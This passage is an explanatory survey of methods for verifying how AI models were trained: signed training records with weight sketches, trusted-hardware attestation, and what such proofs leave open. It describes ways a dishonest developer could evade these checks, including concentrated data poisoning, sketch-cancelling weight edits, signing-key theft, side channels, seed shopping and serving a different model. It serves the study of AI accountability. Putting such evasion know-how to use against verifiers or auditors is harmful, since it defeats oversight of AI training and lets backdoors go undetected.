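Such a proof can support a claim about a model's abilities or show that the model refuses a chosen set of harmful requests. But it can't establish what data the developer trained it on, and it wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless one of the auditor's texts triggered it.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma get the cost down by having a small program watch the training and sign the record. Their system has an untrusted trainer, a prover program on the trainer's own machine, and a trusted verifier who knows the starting weights. It works as follows:

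1. Before each step, the prover program hashes the batch, the optimiser's state and a short summary of the weights, called a *sketch*.
2. After the step, it records the new state and sketch, signs the entry and links it to the one before.
3. It picks about 1% of the steps at random and reruns them straight away on the same machine.
4. The verifier later checks the signatures, the results of the reruns, and whether each step begins where the last one ended. The verifier also compares the released weights with the recorded sketch.

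The verifier therefore doesn't need to repeat any training. The program can discard most of the weights soon after each step because it has already made the checks.

#### What the sketch can miss

A sketch is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by a fixed number. Suppose two weights are 3 and 1, and the fixed numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.6. Changing only one weight changes the sketch, but changing both, to 3.8 and 0.4, leaves it at 2.6.

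Real sketches use many such sums. If a sketch takes ten sums of a row of weights, any change that leaves all ten the same must alter at least 11 weights in that row. This follows from Liu and Sharma's proof that the fixed numbers used in the sums almost certainly have no coincidences that would let a smaller change cancel out in all of them. An attacker can still make changes that the sketch misses, but only by altering many weights.

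#### The forgeries they tried

Liu and Sharma altered random weights in a 100-million-weight model, and the verifier rejected the record almost every time. They also replaced, added and removed training texts without declaring it. By checking 1% of steps, the system caught nearly all attacks that involved enough text to poison a model, based on amounts from earlier research.

In the experiment, these changes were spread evenly over the run. If an attacker put all the undeclared text into one step, that step would have only a 1% chance of being checked. The chance of detection would reach 99% only with 459 false steps. A network might later forget what it learned from a single step, but the experiment didn't test this.

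In another attack, the researchers trained the model honestly, then tried to change its behaviour without changing the sketch. Every attempt shown in their plots still altered the sketch by a detectable amount. In some attempts, they removed the part of each change that the sketch would register. Exact arithmetic would then have left nothing to detect, so detection in those cases seems to depend on rounding errors. An attacker who corrected for those errors might do better.

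#### What it costs and what people must trust

For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method is far closer to practical use than a full cryptographic proof, but it depends on trusting the program that does the signing.

That program runs on a computer controlled by the trainer, who is the party under suspicion. In their security argument, Liu and Sharma assume that a zero-knowledge virtual machine or something equally secure protects the program. Their fast version hides the signing keys in deliberately obscure code, and they assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter that code. But the trainer can study it indefinitely, and breaking it once would let the trainer sign any record. The measured overhead is for this weaker version.

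### Chips that sign what they run

Trusted hardware protects the signing program with a chip instead of obscure code. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's owner. When the program starts, the chip hashes its code. On request, the chip signs a report containing that hash, a fresh number from the verifier, and any values the program adds. Signing this report is called *attestation*. The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the chip is genuine.

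By itself, the report shows only which program the chip loaded. To attest to a training run, the program must hash the data and starting weights as it reads them, hash the final weights, and put these hashes in the report. It must also refuse any other input. A verifier who has read the program and knows its hash can then conclude that the final weights came from that data. If the run uses many chips, each chip must attest, and the program must protect the connections between them.

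The chip trains the model in the normal way, with no equations to prove. The main extra work is encrypting data that leaves the protected area. A job on one accelerator may have little to encrypt, but a large run constantly exchanges gradients between chips, so protecting it can take much more work.

In return, the verifier has to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation an important but incomplete safeguard, because it depends on the chip staying isolated and not leaking information through *side channels*. These are indirect signals, such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access, that an attacker can use to work out secrets. An attacker with physical access to the machine can also read or alter the signals between the processor and its memory. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on commercial server processors.

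A leak of the signing key would be much worse for the verifier than a leak of training data, which would harm the developer's privacy without making the record false. With the key, the developer could sign reports for training that never happened. Cloud customers who use trusted hardware assume that attackers will have limited access to the machines, but a developer trying to deceive a regulator owns the machines and can take them apart.

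Governments may also not want to rely on a chip from another country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs, and they expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years to develop and install. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the trusted hardware very simple, with small devices for tasks such as hashing and comparing. Network taps would collect the evidence, and an isolated system would examine it. Zero-knowledge proofs could later replace that examination if they become practical.

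### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof, with no broken chips and no errors in the equations, shows only that certain final weights follow from certain data, starting weights and settings. It leaves open questions about those inputs and about what happened afterwards.

#### Whether the data is what the developer says

A commitment binds the developer to a file without describing its contents. If the file includes poisoned examples, the proof confirms that the developer trained on them correctly. Training Witnesses and trusted hardware have the same limitation, since they hash whatever data they receive.

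The developer can also prove other facts about the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the weights or the data, such as a count of the documents that match a list of banned texts. An audit can detect only what its calculation tests for. Liu and Sharma's record lets a verifier search for any fragment of text, but the search would miss a paraphrase of a banned document because the paraphrase has different hashes.

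A trusted institution could instead publish a commitment to an approved collection, and the developer could prove that every example belongs to that collection. Someone at the institution would still have to read the data and decide what to approve.

The starting weights raise the same problem. LoRA proofs take the base model as given, so they can't rule out a backdoor that was already in it. As in the original proof-of-learning scheme, the developer needs a chain of trust back to a random initialization.

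#### Whether the developer tried many seeds

A proof confirms that a run started from a given seed, but not that the developer chose the seed fairly. Suppose a developer wants a model with a particular bias that appears in one run out of 100. Training 100 models with different seeds gives a 63% chance of getting at least one, and the developer has to prove only that one. If proving takes a thousand times as long as training, as it does for VeriLoRA, the 100 runs add only about 10% to the total computing time.

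An auditor can prevent a developer from picking a convenient random seed by choosing the seed after the developer has committed to the data and settings. The random batches in zkUnlearner serve a similar purpose, provided the developer registers its key in advance. Trusted hardware could draw the seed inside the chip, but the owner could restart the program until a convenient seed came up. With any of these methods, a developer who disliked the outcome could abandon the run, make a trivial change to the data and register again, so the auditor has to count the runs that developers start but don't finish.

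#### Whether users get the same model

The proof ends with a commitment to the final weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the details of the commitment can check that they match. But most people use commercial models over the internet and see only the answers, which could come from a different model. Xia and colleagues mention that a provider might secretly save money by serving a smaller model or one with its weights stored less precisely. Even an honest provider may compress a model before releasing it, and the compressed weights no longer match the commitment. The provider would have to prove the compression step as well.

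A second kind of zero-knowledge proof can show that a given answer came from the committed model. For a model with 13 billion weights, one such system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass over a 2,048-token text. Newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once, and one reaches up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, the small language model from the earlier experiments. In a blog post, a vendor claims a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100, but the claim has not been peer reviewed.

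With trusted hardware, the chip that serves the model can sign a report containing the hash of the weights it loaded, and a user can compare that hash with the one in the training report. The user's software has to check the signed report each time it connects, because a provider could load the approved model for an inspection and a different one the next day.
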